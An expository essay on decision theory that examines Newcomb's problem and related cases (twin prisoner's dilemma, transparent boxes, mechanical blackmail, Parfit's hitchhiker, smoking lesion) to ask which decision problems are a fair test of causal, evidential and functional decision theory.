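# Fair and unfair decision problems for testing decision theories

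## Newcomb's problem and the complaint that it is unfair

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose without knowing everything that affects the outcome. The main theories all rank acts by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes an act's expected utility as the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. The theories disagree about how to read "leads to". In most real situations the different readings give the same ranking, so philosophers compare the theories on invented cases, called decision problems, where the rankings differ, and look at which agents end up better off.

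If people who follow a decision theory end up worse off, that seems to count against the theory. Its defenders often answer that the problem was unfair because it rewarded agents for something other than choosing well. That answer is plainly right in some cases but looks like an excuse in others. The dispute developed around Newcomb's problem.

### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the following version in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent stands in front of a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted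 that she would take that box alone. The predictor has been right 99% of the time in the past, and has already left.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that most descriptions of the problem omit. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since thinking done earlier could influence the prediction. She cares only about money and only about this round, so she has no reputation to build. The predictor must also be accurate separately among people who take one box and among people who take both. Overall accuracy is not enough, because if 99 people in 100 took both boxes, a predictor who always wrote down "both" would be right 99% of the time with no skill, and every one-boxer would find an empty box.

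With the accuracy at 99% for each group, the averages are:

- One-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

One-boxers come out $979,000 ahead on average, and they would still come out ahead with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal uses this to answer some philosophers who have dismissed the problem as science fiction. A predictor only moderately better than chance is enough to create the problem, and Neal argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could build one today from ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose.

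### What three theories recommend, and why

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses this in the notation of causal statistics. The agent compares the utility she would expect if an outside intervention set her act to each option, without changing anything that the act does not cause. Her act does not cause the contents of the opaque box, so her probability that the box is full, p, is the same for both options. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so an agent who follows CDT takes both.

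A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, also supports taking both boxes, with an argument that needs no formula. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped prepare the boxes, knows what is inside, and will signal which choice would leave her with more money. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore already knows what the advice will be, and it seems odd that she should need an actual friend before acting on it.

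Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act on whose performance, taken as evidence, expected utility is highest. She asks what she would expect to receive given the news that she had taken one box, and what she would expect given the news that she had taken both. Her having taken one box would be strong evidence of a full one. So her two figures are simply the averages above, $990,000 and $11,000, and she takes one box. (Some philosophers have refined EDT in ways that make it favour two-boxing. The standard version does not, provided the agent is not already certain that she will take both.)

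Yudkowsky and Soares themselves propose functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of the mathematical function that her decision process computes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 though neither causes the other's answer. When the agent supposes that her reasoning concludes "one box", she also supposes that the predictor's model of that reasoning reached "one box", with a 1% allowance for error. Her expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one.

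EDT and FDT disagree in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, like a CDT agent, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning.

Both the CDT and FDT verdicts depend on further assumptions. A follower of FDT has to suppose that a function returns a particular output, even though that may be mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do this, and in Newcomb's problem they specify the link between agent and predictor by hand. The CDT verdict depends largely on how the predictor works. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts in full. If the simulation is conscious, an agent deliberating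 in front of the boxes cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice does cause the box to be full or empty. Neal concludes that CDT then favours one-boxing too. The usual claim that CDT favours two-boxing assumes that the agent is sure she is not a simulation.

### Acts, policies, procedures and theories

People say that Newcomb's problem "punishes CDT", and the phrase is ambiguous in a way that matters for whether the punishment is fair.

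An act is what the agent does, such as taking one box. A policy specifies what she would do for each thing she might observe in a problem. In the standard problem she sees nothing informative before she chooses, so her policy amounts to her act. If both boxes are transparent, her policy includes more than her act, because it covers what she would do on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. A predictor may decide whether to fill the box based on what she would do if she saw it full. An agent can then face an empty box because of what she would have done if it had been full.

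A decision procedure is the rule or program an agent uses to make choices. Many procedures can yield the same policy. For example, one person might take a single box after calculating with conditional probabilities, and another because he was taught not to be greedy. A predictor who forecasts only what they will take fills the box for both.

A decision theory is a general claim about which choices are rational. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the formula for such a theory can be read as a constraint on how an agent evaluates hypothetical acts, as advice about what to model, or as a step-by-step algorithm that a person could follow or a programmer could write into a machine. The theory is itself a procedure only on the algorithmic reading. Someone may take both boxes every time, as CDT recommends, out of habit and without ever doing a causal calculation. A problem could therefore "punish CDT"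 either by paying badly for the acts that CDT recommends or by paying badly anyone who calculates as CDT does, whatever she chooses. Newcomb's predictor, as usually described, does only the first, though everyone who follows CDT competently is paid badly as a result.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers argue against CDT on the grounds that they leave, on average, with far more money than two-boxers. This is predictable, so bad luck cannot explain it, and money is by stipulation all that the agent wants. They conclude that a theory is a bad guide to getting what one wants if it leads its followers to a foreseeably poorer result when another choice was open to them. The philosopher David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, reported the argument as a taunt: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?

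Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, drew a different conclusion from the one-boxers' wealth. If someone is good at prediction and "rewards predicted irrationality richly", they wrote, then irrational people will get rich. Lewis adopted this answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and that by the time a two-boxer chose, there was no million for her to take. He preferred to say that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality, since the money is in place before the choice and is not caused by it.

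This reply assumes that one-boxing is irrational, but that is what the two sides are arguing about, and a one-boxer has no reason to grant it. Lewis saw this difficulty and asked whether both sides could agree that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor could arrange for the irrational choice to be rewarded.

Lewis found that a follower of EDT need not agree, because no predictor can reward whichever choice EDT condemns. Suppose a predictor announces that the million will go only to people about to make that choice. If EDT condemns taking one box, the million goes to one-boxers, so one-boxing is the better news and EDT favours it. If EDT condemns taking both, the million goes to two-boxers, so EDT favours taking both. If the options tie, EDT condemns neither and the predictor never leaves the million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and the options do not tie. Every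 case ends in contradiction, so no such problem can exist. One objection is that an agent already certain of taking both boxes escapes the argument, because she can no longer ask what one-boxing would indicate. Lewis answered that an agent who is certain what she will do has stopped deliberating.

A follower of EDT can never foresee, when she chooses, that the option she considers rational predictably pays less, whereas a follower of CDT foresees this every time she meets Newcomb's predictor. Lewis called the result a standoff because two-boxers can consistently deny that their smaller winnings prove two-boxing irrational, and one-boxers can consistently maintain that they do. *Richness and rationality*, a later article on the argument, also defends the view that it leaves the dispute over CDT unresolved.

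Part of the deadlock comes from an unstated standard of success. Sjölander complains that authors regularly say one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and in Newcomb's problem the verdict depends heavily on that definition. Suppose a teacher converts a thousand one-boxers to two-boxing. If the lesson takes place after the predictor has filled the boxes, each pupil gains $1,000. If it takes place before, and the predictor takes it into account, each pupil loses $979,000 on average. CDT is consistent with both results. A follower of CDT who learned of the game early enough would sign a binding pledge to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to put the million dollars in it. But she denies that this gives her any reason to give up $1,000 once the predictor has gone.

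### The alphabetical chooser

Gibbard and Harper were surely right that wealth in a specially built problem need not be a sign of good judgment, and in some cases nobody would think it was.

Yudkowsky's 2010 monograph on timeless decision theory describes a predictor who pays only agents who choose by alphabetical order. In a simple version, the options are "left" and "right", and the predictor, again 99% reliable, gives $1,000,000 to an agent who chooses "left" because it comes first in the alphabet. Agents who choose "right", or who choose "left" for any other reason, get nothing. Alphabetical choosers average $990,000. Other agents get the money only when the predictor misreads them, so they average at most $10,000. The gap is about as wide as in Newcomb's problem, and alphabetical choosers could taunt everyone else in the same way. Yet no one would conclude that alphabetical order is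 a sound basis for decisions. Yudkowsky's earlier essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, gives a cruder example, in which a being rewards people born with a particular gene, whatever they choose.

Two-boxers can say that Newcomb's problem belongs with these cases, and that one-boxers are like the alphabetical choosers. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison. The alphabetical predictor looks at how an agent reached her choice, so two people who both choose "left" can receive different sums. Newcomb's predictor looks only at what the agent will choose, and treats all one-boxers alike. In their words, the problem "punishes two-boxers", not rational agents. They add that the alphabetical rule is foolish in almost every other decision, so its one success is easy to explain away. Explaining away a new theory's success in the same way, without independent evidence that the theory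 is foolish, would beg the question.

That difference is real, but a causal decision theorist may doubt that it is the relevant one. By the time she chooses, each predictor has already settled the money based on some earlier fact about her, and she can change neither what Newcomb's predictor foresaw nor what the alphabetical predictor detected. She may add that she takes both boxes *because* she reasons as CDT requires, so a penalty on that choice falls on everyone who reasons as she does. A one-boxer will reply that she could have taken one box. What, if anything, is the relevant difference between the two predictors, and when can a loss be held against the theory whose followers suffer it?

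## Writing down what the payoffs depend on

Newcomb's predictor and the alphabetical predictor both settle the money before the agent chooses, so timing cannot be what separates them. To find out what does, one can write each problem as a payoff mechanism, a step-by-step specification of how the problem turns facts about an agent into an outcome, and then list every fact about the agent that any step uses. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

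1. The predictor works out how many boxes the agent will take.
2. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the answer is one, and leaves the box empty otherwise.
3. The agent takes one box or both.
4. She keeps whatever is in the boxes she took.

The payoffs here depend only on what she will take (step 1) and what she took (step 4). With the alphabetical predictor, they also depend on why she chooses as she does.

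Descriptions of decision problems often leave out some of what the payoffs depend on. Neal thinks someone could build a predictor today that works from statistical patterns. Suppose it has found that most economists take both boxes, and so leaves the opaque box empty for every economist. An economist who takes one box then gets nothing, while a nurse who does the same gets a million. Because the payoffs here depend on people's professions, this is a different problem from the one in the four steps above, although both are called Newcomb's problem.

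Sjölander's structural equations make the list harder to fudge. Each variable has its own equation, with its direct causes on the right-hand side, and one of the variables is the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem looks awkward in this form because the prediction comes before the act, so the act cannot appear in the equation for the prediction. Something earlier has to appear there, most obviously the agent's decision theory together with her beliefs. The predictor then seems to respond to her theory, as a causal decision theorist might have suspected.

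Sjölander assumes that any two theories that dictate the same act face the same chance of a two-boxing prediction, which answers this worry. The theory then affects the prediction only by affecting the act. Yudkowsky's 2010 monograph on timeless decision theory calls the general property algorithm-invariance. A problem is algorithm-invariant if agents who make the same choices get the same payoff, whatever algorithm led them to those choices. The predictor may learn about the choice by scanning a brain or reading a diary, as long as the payoff would stay the same if a different algorithm produced the same choice.

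### Acts, decisions and policies

The monograph also sorts problems by which facts about the agent the mechanism may depend on. In an **action-determined** problem, the only such facts are the acts she has already performed. A bet on a horse race is one example, because the payout depends on the ticket she bought and on the horses. In a **decision-determined** problem, the mechanism may also depend on what she will choose in decisions she actually faces, but on nothing else about her. The four-step version of Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor fills the box before she acts.

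In a wider class of problems, payoffs can also depend on choices the agent never gets to make. Suppose an employer hires only applicants she predicts would hand in a lost wallet. Even if no applicant ever comes across a lost wallet, their wages depend on what they would do with one. The problem is not decision-determined, but it still treats any two applicants alike if they would do the same things in the same circumstances.

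Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* defends fairness in this wider sense. (Logical decision theory is its name for the family that includes FDT and TDT.) On its account, a problem is fair by FDT's standards if the payoff depends on how the agent is disposed to behave, in any situation, and on no other aspect of the agent's code.

The wider test has a compact statement. Let *p* be a program, or any other decision procedure, and let policy(*p*) be the policy of an agent who runs *p*, including what she would do in situations she never reaches. A problem is **policy-determined** if there is a single function *f* such that, for every program *p*,

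payoff(*p*) = *f*(policy(*p*)).

Equivalently, payoff(*p*) = payoff(*q*) whenever policy(*p*) = policy(*q*). Logicians call such a problem extensional because its payoffs depend on what a program outputs for each input and not on how the program is written.

One can picture the problem as a world with a slot for a program. Everything else, including the agent's body, her bank balance and the predictor's habits, stays fixed while different programs go into the slot. A mechanism that only runs the program and uses its answers must pass the test, but one that inspects the program's text or measures how long it runs may fail.

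The three classes are nested. Every action-determined problem is decision-determined, because a decision-determined problem allows the mechanism to use future choices but doesn't require it to. Every decision-determined problem is policy-determined, because an agent's policy fixes what she chooses in each decision she faces, whether the mechanism uses that choice before or after she makes it. The classes are not identical, since Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, and the wallet problem is policy-determined but not decision-determined.

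Theory-punishing problems, which pay agents by their decision procedure whatever they choose, lie outside all three classes. An example on Arbital is a being called Omicron who hits followers of CDT with a sledgehammer regardless of what they do. If a woman calculates as CDT requires and a man looks up each choice in a memorised list of all CDT's recommendations, they have the same policy, but Omicron hits only her. No function of policy can therefore describe what Omicron does, and the same is true of the alphabetical predictor. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, would pay an alphabetical chooser, since "one-box" comes before "two-box" in the dictionary.

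Some problems fall outside the policy-determined class without anyone setting out to penalize a particular decision theory. Arbital mentions games between programs in which a cautious player cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Suppose two programs both always cooperate, but one is three lines long and the other is so tangled that nobody can prove anything about it. The cautious player will cooperate only with the short one. The test detects only that the payoffs depend on something other than policy. Whether that dependence is unreasonable is a separate question, and in the cautious player's case it probably isn't.

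Arbital also describes a case that seems to break the nesting. A $20 bill lies in the street. Two days ago, a powerful being would have bombed an orphanage if the algorithm of logical decision theory, specifically, was going to lead to picking up the bill. The being has no such rule about CDT. A follower of CDT picks up the bill and reasons that a follower of logical decision theory would have got the same payoff from the same act, because nothing anyone does now can affect what happened two days ago. She concludes that the payoff depends only on the physical act and that the problem is fair.

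If she is making a mistake, it is that she reads "depends" as covering only what the act causes. A full description of the mechanism starts two days earlier and has to name logical decision theory in its first step, which puts the problem outside all three classes. The nesting therefore holds for complete mechanisms, but it can fail when someone classifies a problem using only the parts of the mechanism they think matter.

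### Two vaccines

People who argue from wealth usually start with a record of who got what, but such a record cannot show which class a problem belongs to. Suppose a town offers two vaccines, red and blue, before an epidemic that will reach everyone. Five hundred residents decide by procedure P and all ask for red, while another five hundred decide by procedure Q and all ask for blue. Of the people who asked for red, 450 fall ill, compared with 50 of those who asked for blue.

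At least three different clinics could have produced these figures:

- At an ordinary clinic, the red vaccine protects one person in ten and the blue protects nine in ten. Patients get what they ask for.
- At a forecasting clinic, the colours mean nothing. The night before, a nurse who never errs forecasts what each patient will ask for. She prepares a strong dose, which protects nine people in ten, for those who will ask for blue, and a weak dose, which protects one in ten, for those who will ask for red.
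- At an interviewing clinic, the colours mean nothing either. The nurse finds out how each patient reasons, and gives the strong dose to users of Q and the weak dose to users of P, whatever they ask for.

The ordinary clinic is an action-determined problem, the forecasting clinic is a decision-determined one, and the interviewing clinic punishes a procedure. To tell them apart, we would have to know what happens to a user of P who asks for blue. At the ordinary clinic, she has a nine in ten chance of staying well. At the forecasting clinic, she has the same chance, provided the nurse predicted her request. At the interviewing clinic, she has a one in ten chance. The town's records contain no such person, and adding another thousand residents would not help if everyone who uses P asks for red.

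Records of Newcomb's problem have the same gap. Everyone who follows CDT competently takes both boxes, so no list of winnings, however long, can show whether the predictor penalises two-boxing or causal reasoning. We can tell which only from a description of how the predictor works.

A fuller record can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a few users of P do ask for blue at the ordinary clinic, and half of them fall ill, perhaps because they are old and the blue vaccine works less well in old people. The clinic would then look biased against P. But in the picture of a world with a slot, age is part of the world. If we hold a patient's body fixed and change her decision procedure, her chance of illness with the blue vaccine stays the same. The mechanism therefore passes the test, and the gap in the figures comes from comparing patients with different bodies.

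### Chance in the mechanism

The ordinary clinic also shows that a mechanism can involve chance and still pass the test. Two people who asked for blue ran the same risk, even if one stays well and the other falls ill. When the mechanism is random, *f* gives each policy a lottery over outcomes instead of a fixed outcome, and the test requires only that agents with the same policy face the same lottery.

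At 99% accuracy, Newcomb's predictor gives every one-boxer the same lottery, a 99% chance of the million. A one-boxer who finds the box empty is unlucky, but she has no complaint about fairness. She would have a complaint if the predictor's errors depended on how people reason. If it correctly predicted 99% of the one-boxers who calculate with conditional probabilities, but only 80% of those who take one box out of habit, the calculators would average $990,000 and the others $800,000 for the same act. The problem would then no longer be decision-determined, even though the predictor is trying to detect only the choice. Neal's condition that the predictor be accurate separately among one-boxers and among two-boxers does not exclude this case, but Sjölander's assumption does, because it equalises the chance of error across theories that dictate the same act.

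If agents can also decide by chance, it matters what counts as their choice. In the original formulation of Newcomb's problem, according to Arbital, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will flip a coin to decide. Someone who takes only that box because of a coin flip gets nothing, while someone who takes only that box without flipping a coin gets the million. The coin clause therefore breaks a rule that payoffs may depend only on which boxes an agent ends up taking. It passes the policy test if a policy can include "take one box on heads and both on tails", since the predictor treats everyone with that policy alike. According to Arbital, it is better to drop the clause and let the predictor foresee how the coin will land, which avoids the difficulty.

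### Gloria

Yudkowsky's monograph introduces an agent called Gloria, who looks at the map from decisions to outcomes and makes the decision that maps to the best outcome. A short proof shows that no agent does better than Gloria on decision-determined problems.

Suppose there are finitely many available decisions. For each decision *d*, let *f*(*d*) be the outcome, or the lottery over outcomes, that the mechanism gives to an agent who decides *d*, and let U(*f*(*d*)) be its expected utility. Gloria makes a decision *d*\* that maximizes U(*f*(*d*)). Any other agent in the same problem makes some decision *e* from the same list. Because the problem is decision-determined, she receives *f*(*e*) however she arrived at *e*. Her expected utility is therefore U(*f*(*e*)), which is no higher than Gloria's U(*f*(*d*\*)).

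The result concerns expected utility, so another agent can still win more than Gloria in a single case. In Newcomb's problem, Gloria takes one box because the map gives that decision the higher average payoff, but a two-boxer whom the predictor misreads gets $1,001,000, more than Gloria can ever win. The proof extends to policy-determined problems if Gloria maximises over whole policies. If she considered only the decisions in front of her, she could lose the job with the employer who cares about wallets to someone who had also considered what to do with a wallet.

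The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that **a single map applies to every agent**. This fails with the alphabetical predictor, where "left" usually leads to the million for an alphabetical chooser but usually leads to nothing for Gloria, who would choose it because of the money. She can make the best decision on her own map and still get far less than the alphabetical chooser. Decision-determined problems satisfy this assumption by definition, so it holds wherever the proof is supposed to apply.

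The other assumption is that **Gloria knows the map and her beliefs about it are true**. The definition of the class doesn't guarantee this. If Gloria wrongly believed that the red vaccine was better, she would ask for it at the ordinary clinic and probably fall ill, even though the problem is fair. An agent can also fail to know the map when the mechanism contains a copy of her own procedure.

Gloria is defined by what she maximises, and the proof doesn't show how an agent could do this. In an action-determined problem, the map from acts to outcomes records what each act causes, so a follower of CDT who knows the causal facts chooses as Gloria does. This explains Arbital's claim that CDT agents end up as rich as anyone on problems of that kind. FDT is meant to match Gloria on the wider classes too, but it can do so only to the extent that an agent can correctly work out what would follow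 if her own decision function returned a different answer. No general method for doing this exists yet.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can agree that the map is correct, that Gloria maximises it and that Gloria will be richer. But she denies that an agent should maximise it once the boxes are full or empty. The proof establishes who will end up with the most money, on average, among agents facing the same mechanism. It supports a verdict on rationality only if decision-determined problems are a fair test, and she may suspect that whoever defined the class had FDT in mind.

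### The 2017 standard

Seven years after the monograph, Yudkowsky and Soares put the idea more loosely. They call a problem fair if the agent has accurate beliefs and what she gets "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". These two conditions correspond roughly to Gloria's two assumptions. If only behaviour matters, the same map applies to every agent, and an agent with accurate beliefs won't lose because someone misinformed her. The condition about beliefs matches less closely, because the proof requires the agent to have worked out what the map is, and she may have no false beliefs and still not have done so.

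"Behavior" has to include what the agent would do in circumstances that may never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares count it in FDT's favour that it does well against a blackmailer who writes only to people who would pay. An agent who would refuse never gets the letter, so she is safe because of a choice she never has to make. Their standard is therefore closer to the policy test than to the narrower, decision-determined test.

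It is stricter than Arbital's version in one respect. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The mind reader pays everyone who would two-box the same amount, so the problem passes a test that allows payoffs to depend on behaviour in any situation. Yudkowsky and Soares group it with the cases in which no decision theory is safe, because they say the mind reader punishes an agent for behaving rationally in a different problem.

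But the person describing the problems partly decides where one ends and another begins. Suppose the mind reader's visit and Newcomb's problem are two stages of a single game, and the agent knows the rules of both from the start. Taking both boxes then earns the mind reader's million plus an average of $11,000, while taking one box earns an average of $990,000. An FDT agent would take both boxes and do as well as anyone. She misses the mind reader's million only when she settles her approach to Newcomb's problem without knowing that another million depends on it. In this example, at least, the requirement of accurate beliefs matters more than the phrase "in the dilemma at hand", provided that those beliefs cover everything that depends on the choice.

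Yudkowsky and Soares present the standard as unfinished. They suggest that one decision theory may match or beat all its rivals on fair problems "if a satisfactory notion of 'fairness' can be formalized", and report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to another theory. Their intuitive notion of fairness is stricter than the condition payoff(*p*) = *f*(policy(*p*)). A game that penalises anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent satisfies this condition, but they still regard it as unfair to that agent.

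## Sorting the standard problems

Like Newcomb's problem, several well-known cases have fair and unfair versions that share a name but use different payoff mechanisms.

### Newcomb's problem and Nozick's footnote

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, traces the rule against coin-flippers to a footnote in Nozick's original article. Under this rule, with a perfect predictor, someone who takes one box on heads and both on tails gets nothing on heads and $1,000 on tails, an average of $500. Without the rule, the coin-flipper would average $500,500 if the predictor foresaw the toss.

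The footnote makes Nozick's version fail the decision-determined test, but it does not excuse two-boxers, because it penalises only people who toss coins. A follower of CDT who takes both boxes without tossing a coin loses the million for the same reason as before.

Death in Damascus, where Death predicts which city a traveller will choose and waits there, is decision-determined, like Newcomb's problem without the footnote.

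### Whose twin?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT reasons that she cannot affect her twin's choice and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each, whereas two followers of FDT both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

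The story does not say who sits in the other room when a different player takes part. If the organisers copy whoever is playing, a CDT follower meets another CDT follower, and an FDT follower meets another FDT follower. The mechanism then runs the player's own procedure twice on the same question, so it uses only what she chooses in a decision she actually faces. That makes the problem decision-determined, and by that standard the CDT follower's $1,000 is a loss in a fair problem.

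Now suppose the other room always contains the same program, a copy of one particular FDT follower, and that the program always believes it is playing its twin, so it cooperates with everyone. A player who cooperates gets $1,000,000 and a player who defects gets $1,001,000, so a CDT follower beats the original FDT follower by $1,000. This mechanism is action-determined because the program's move is fixed. But the original FDT follower is in a peculiar position, because she is playing against her own procedure, and if that procedure defected, the program would defect too.

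Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, draw the same distinction with smaller payoffs: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, CDT values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it recommends defecting. Soares and Fallenstein accept that reasoning for a programmer who can alter one agent after someone has copied it, because the opponent is already a fixed program. They reject it for a programmer who is writing an agent that will later play a copy of itself, because the opponent will be a copy of whatever the programmer writes.

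### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see what is in both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares have the predictor fill the larger box if and only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. A policy now has two parts, and with 99% accuracy the averages are:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Average payoff |
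|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

Followers of CDT take both boxes whatever they see. So do followers of EDT, because once they can see what the boxes contain, taking one box is no longer evidence that the money is there. Both groups average $11,000, while FDT followers average $990,010.

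Most people who would take both boxes if they saw both full never do see both full. They get less money because of a choice they never get to make, so the problem is not decision-determined. It is still policy-determined, because any two people with the same row in the table face the same lottery. Bomb, a variant in which the box FDT favours visibly contains a bomb, is also policy-determined but not decision-determined.

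The words "on seeing both boxes full" are essential. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) is a philosopher's critique based on his referee report on a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In its version of the problem, a demon fills the box if she predicts that the participant will take one box, but Schwarz does not specify what the participant sees. Suppose a man would take one box if he saw the million and both if he did not. The demon will be right about him whether she fills the box or leaves it empty. She will be wrong either way about a woman who would take both boxes if she saw the million and one if she did not. Schwarz's description therefore does not fix a payoff for every policy, so we cannot classify the problem without knowing what the participant sees.

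### Mechanical blackmail

The blackmail case has the same structure, but with a loss in place of a prize. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret damaging to both her and her victim. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 can stop it. The blackmailer doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim would pay on receiving her letter.

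With a perfect predictor, people who would pay lose $1,000 and people who would refuse lose nothing, because they never get a letter. The refusers' outcome depends on how they would respond to a letter they never receive, so the problem is policy-determined but not decision-determined. Followers of CDT and EDT pay, since once the letter arrives they can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000.

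If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, refusing carries a risk. Let e be the chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, and suppose that she always identifies payers correctly. A policy of paying costs $1,000 for certain, while a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average. Refusing is therefore the better policy whenever e is below 0.1%.

| Chance of blackmailing a refuser | Average loss from refusing | Loss from paying | Better policy |
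|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Tie |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares handle the 0.09% case correctly, but then write that an FDT follower pays if the chance of error is 0.011%. This is inconsistent with their own arithmetic, by which refusing would cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%. The threshold hardly changes if the blackmailer also overlooks some payers. If she is equally likely to misjudge payers and refusers, refusing is better when that likelihood is below about 0.0999%.

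More generally, refusing is the better policy when the error rate is below the demand divided by the damage. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher demands $100 million from an AI system that trades stocks and threatens it with a loss of $150 million. Refusing is then better unless the researcher wrongly targets more than two refusers in three. Schwarz instead considers a demand of $1 to prevent ruin, and says it would be insane not to pay. A commenter objects that FDT would recommend paying if the blackmailer is fallible. Schwarz agrees that this depends on how fallible she is, but says that FDT still recommends refusing if she is reliable enough. If ruin costs $100,000, "reliable enough" means wrongly targeting fewer than one refuser in 100,000, so the disagreement remains but concerns a very narrow range of cases.

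Schwarz also notes that blackmailers would rarely bother vengeful CDT followers, who would rather see both sides ruined than give in. This supports the verdict that agents in this problem do not do worse merely because of the theory they follow. The blackmailer leaves both vengeful CDT followers and FDT followers alone because neither would pay. If she misjudged people who refuse out of spite more often than people who refuse after a calculation, the mechanism would depend on more than policy and would fail the test.

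### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man stranded in the desert who can promise a passing driver a reward but cannot pay until he reaches town. Once there, he has nothing to gain by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares set the reward at $1,000 and count being left to die as equivalent to losing $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and EDT would keep the money once they were safe, so a driver who can predict this leaves them behind.

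Yudkowsky likes the example because the driver has no interest in anyone's theory of rationality. In his version, the trip costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and a grateful passenger would pay $100. A selfish driver therefore picks up those who will pay and leaves the rest. Gibbard and Harper accuse Newcomb's predictor of setting out to reward irrational people, but that accusation is hard to make against this driver.

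We can't tell from the driver's motives what the payoffs depend on, though. If she looks up whether the man has paid other drivers, the problem is action-determined, and a CDT follower has an ordinary reason to build a good reputation. If she can foresee whether he would pay, the problem is policy-determined. It is not strictly decision-determined, because a man she leaves in the desert never reaches the cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem equivalent to the transparent boxes, and they are right when the driver has this foresight.

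But in their own description, as in Parfit's, she detects lies. A lie detector responds to what the man believes about himself. Someone who sincerely expects to pay, and then finds in town that he would rather not, gets the ride and keeps his money. Someone else may be certain to pay but look shifty while working out whether to, and be left to die. For this reason Yudkowsky says that the hitchhiker is "not a purely decision-determined problem". Some people may blush more readily because of how they reason, and others may be wrong about their own trustworthiness. He says that the realistic case shows "decision-contamination", meaning that the driver's treatment of the man depends partly on what he would do and partly on other things. (The toxin puzzle, which pays people for forming an intention, raises the problem of rewarded states of mind more directly.)

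Yudkowsky thinks that even slight contamination is a problem for CDT. If the man's disposition shifts the driver's decision by one part in 10,000, a calculation that ignores this will be wrong by a similar amount. This seems right, but it does not show how much of a CDT follower's loss in the desert comes from his unwillingness to pay and how much comes from the driver's reaction to his face. Separating the two would require knowing how drivers treat people who reason as he does but would pay.

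### The smoking lesion

In place of the smoking lesion, which makes smoking a sign of cancer but not a cause of it, Yudkowsky uses an example about chewing gum, so that readers will not be distracted by what they know about cigarettes. A gene called CGTA makes people both likely to chew gum and likely to die of throat abscesses, and gum gives some protection:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
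| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum-chewers die far more often overall than non-chewers because most gum-chewers have the gene. Yudkowsky does not think this reflects badly on how they choose. Two people who both chew gum can face different risks of death, 89% with the gene and 8% without it, because "the background of the problem treats them differently". He therefore does not consider the problem decision-determined.

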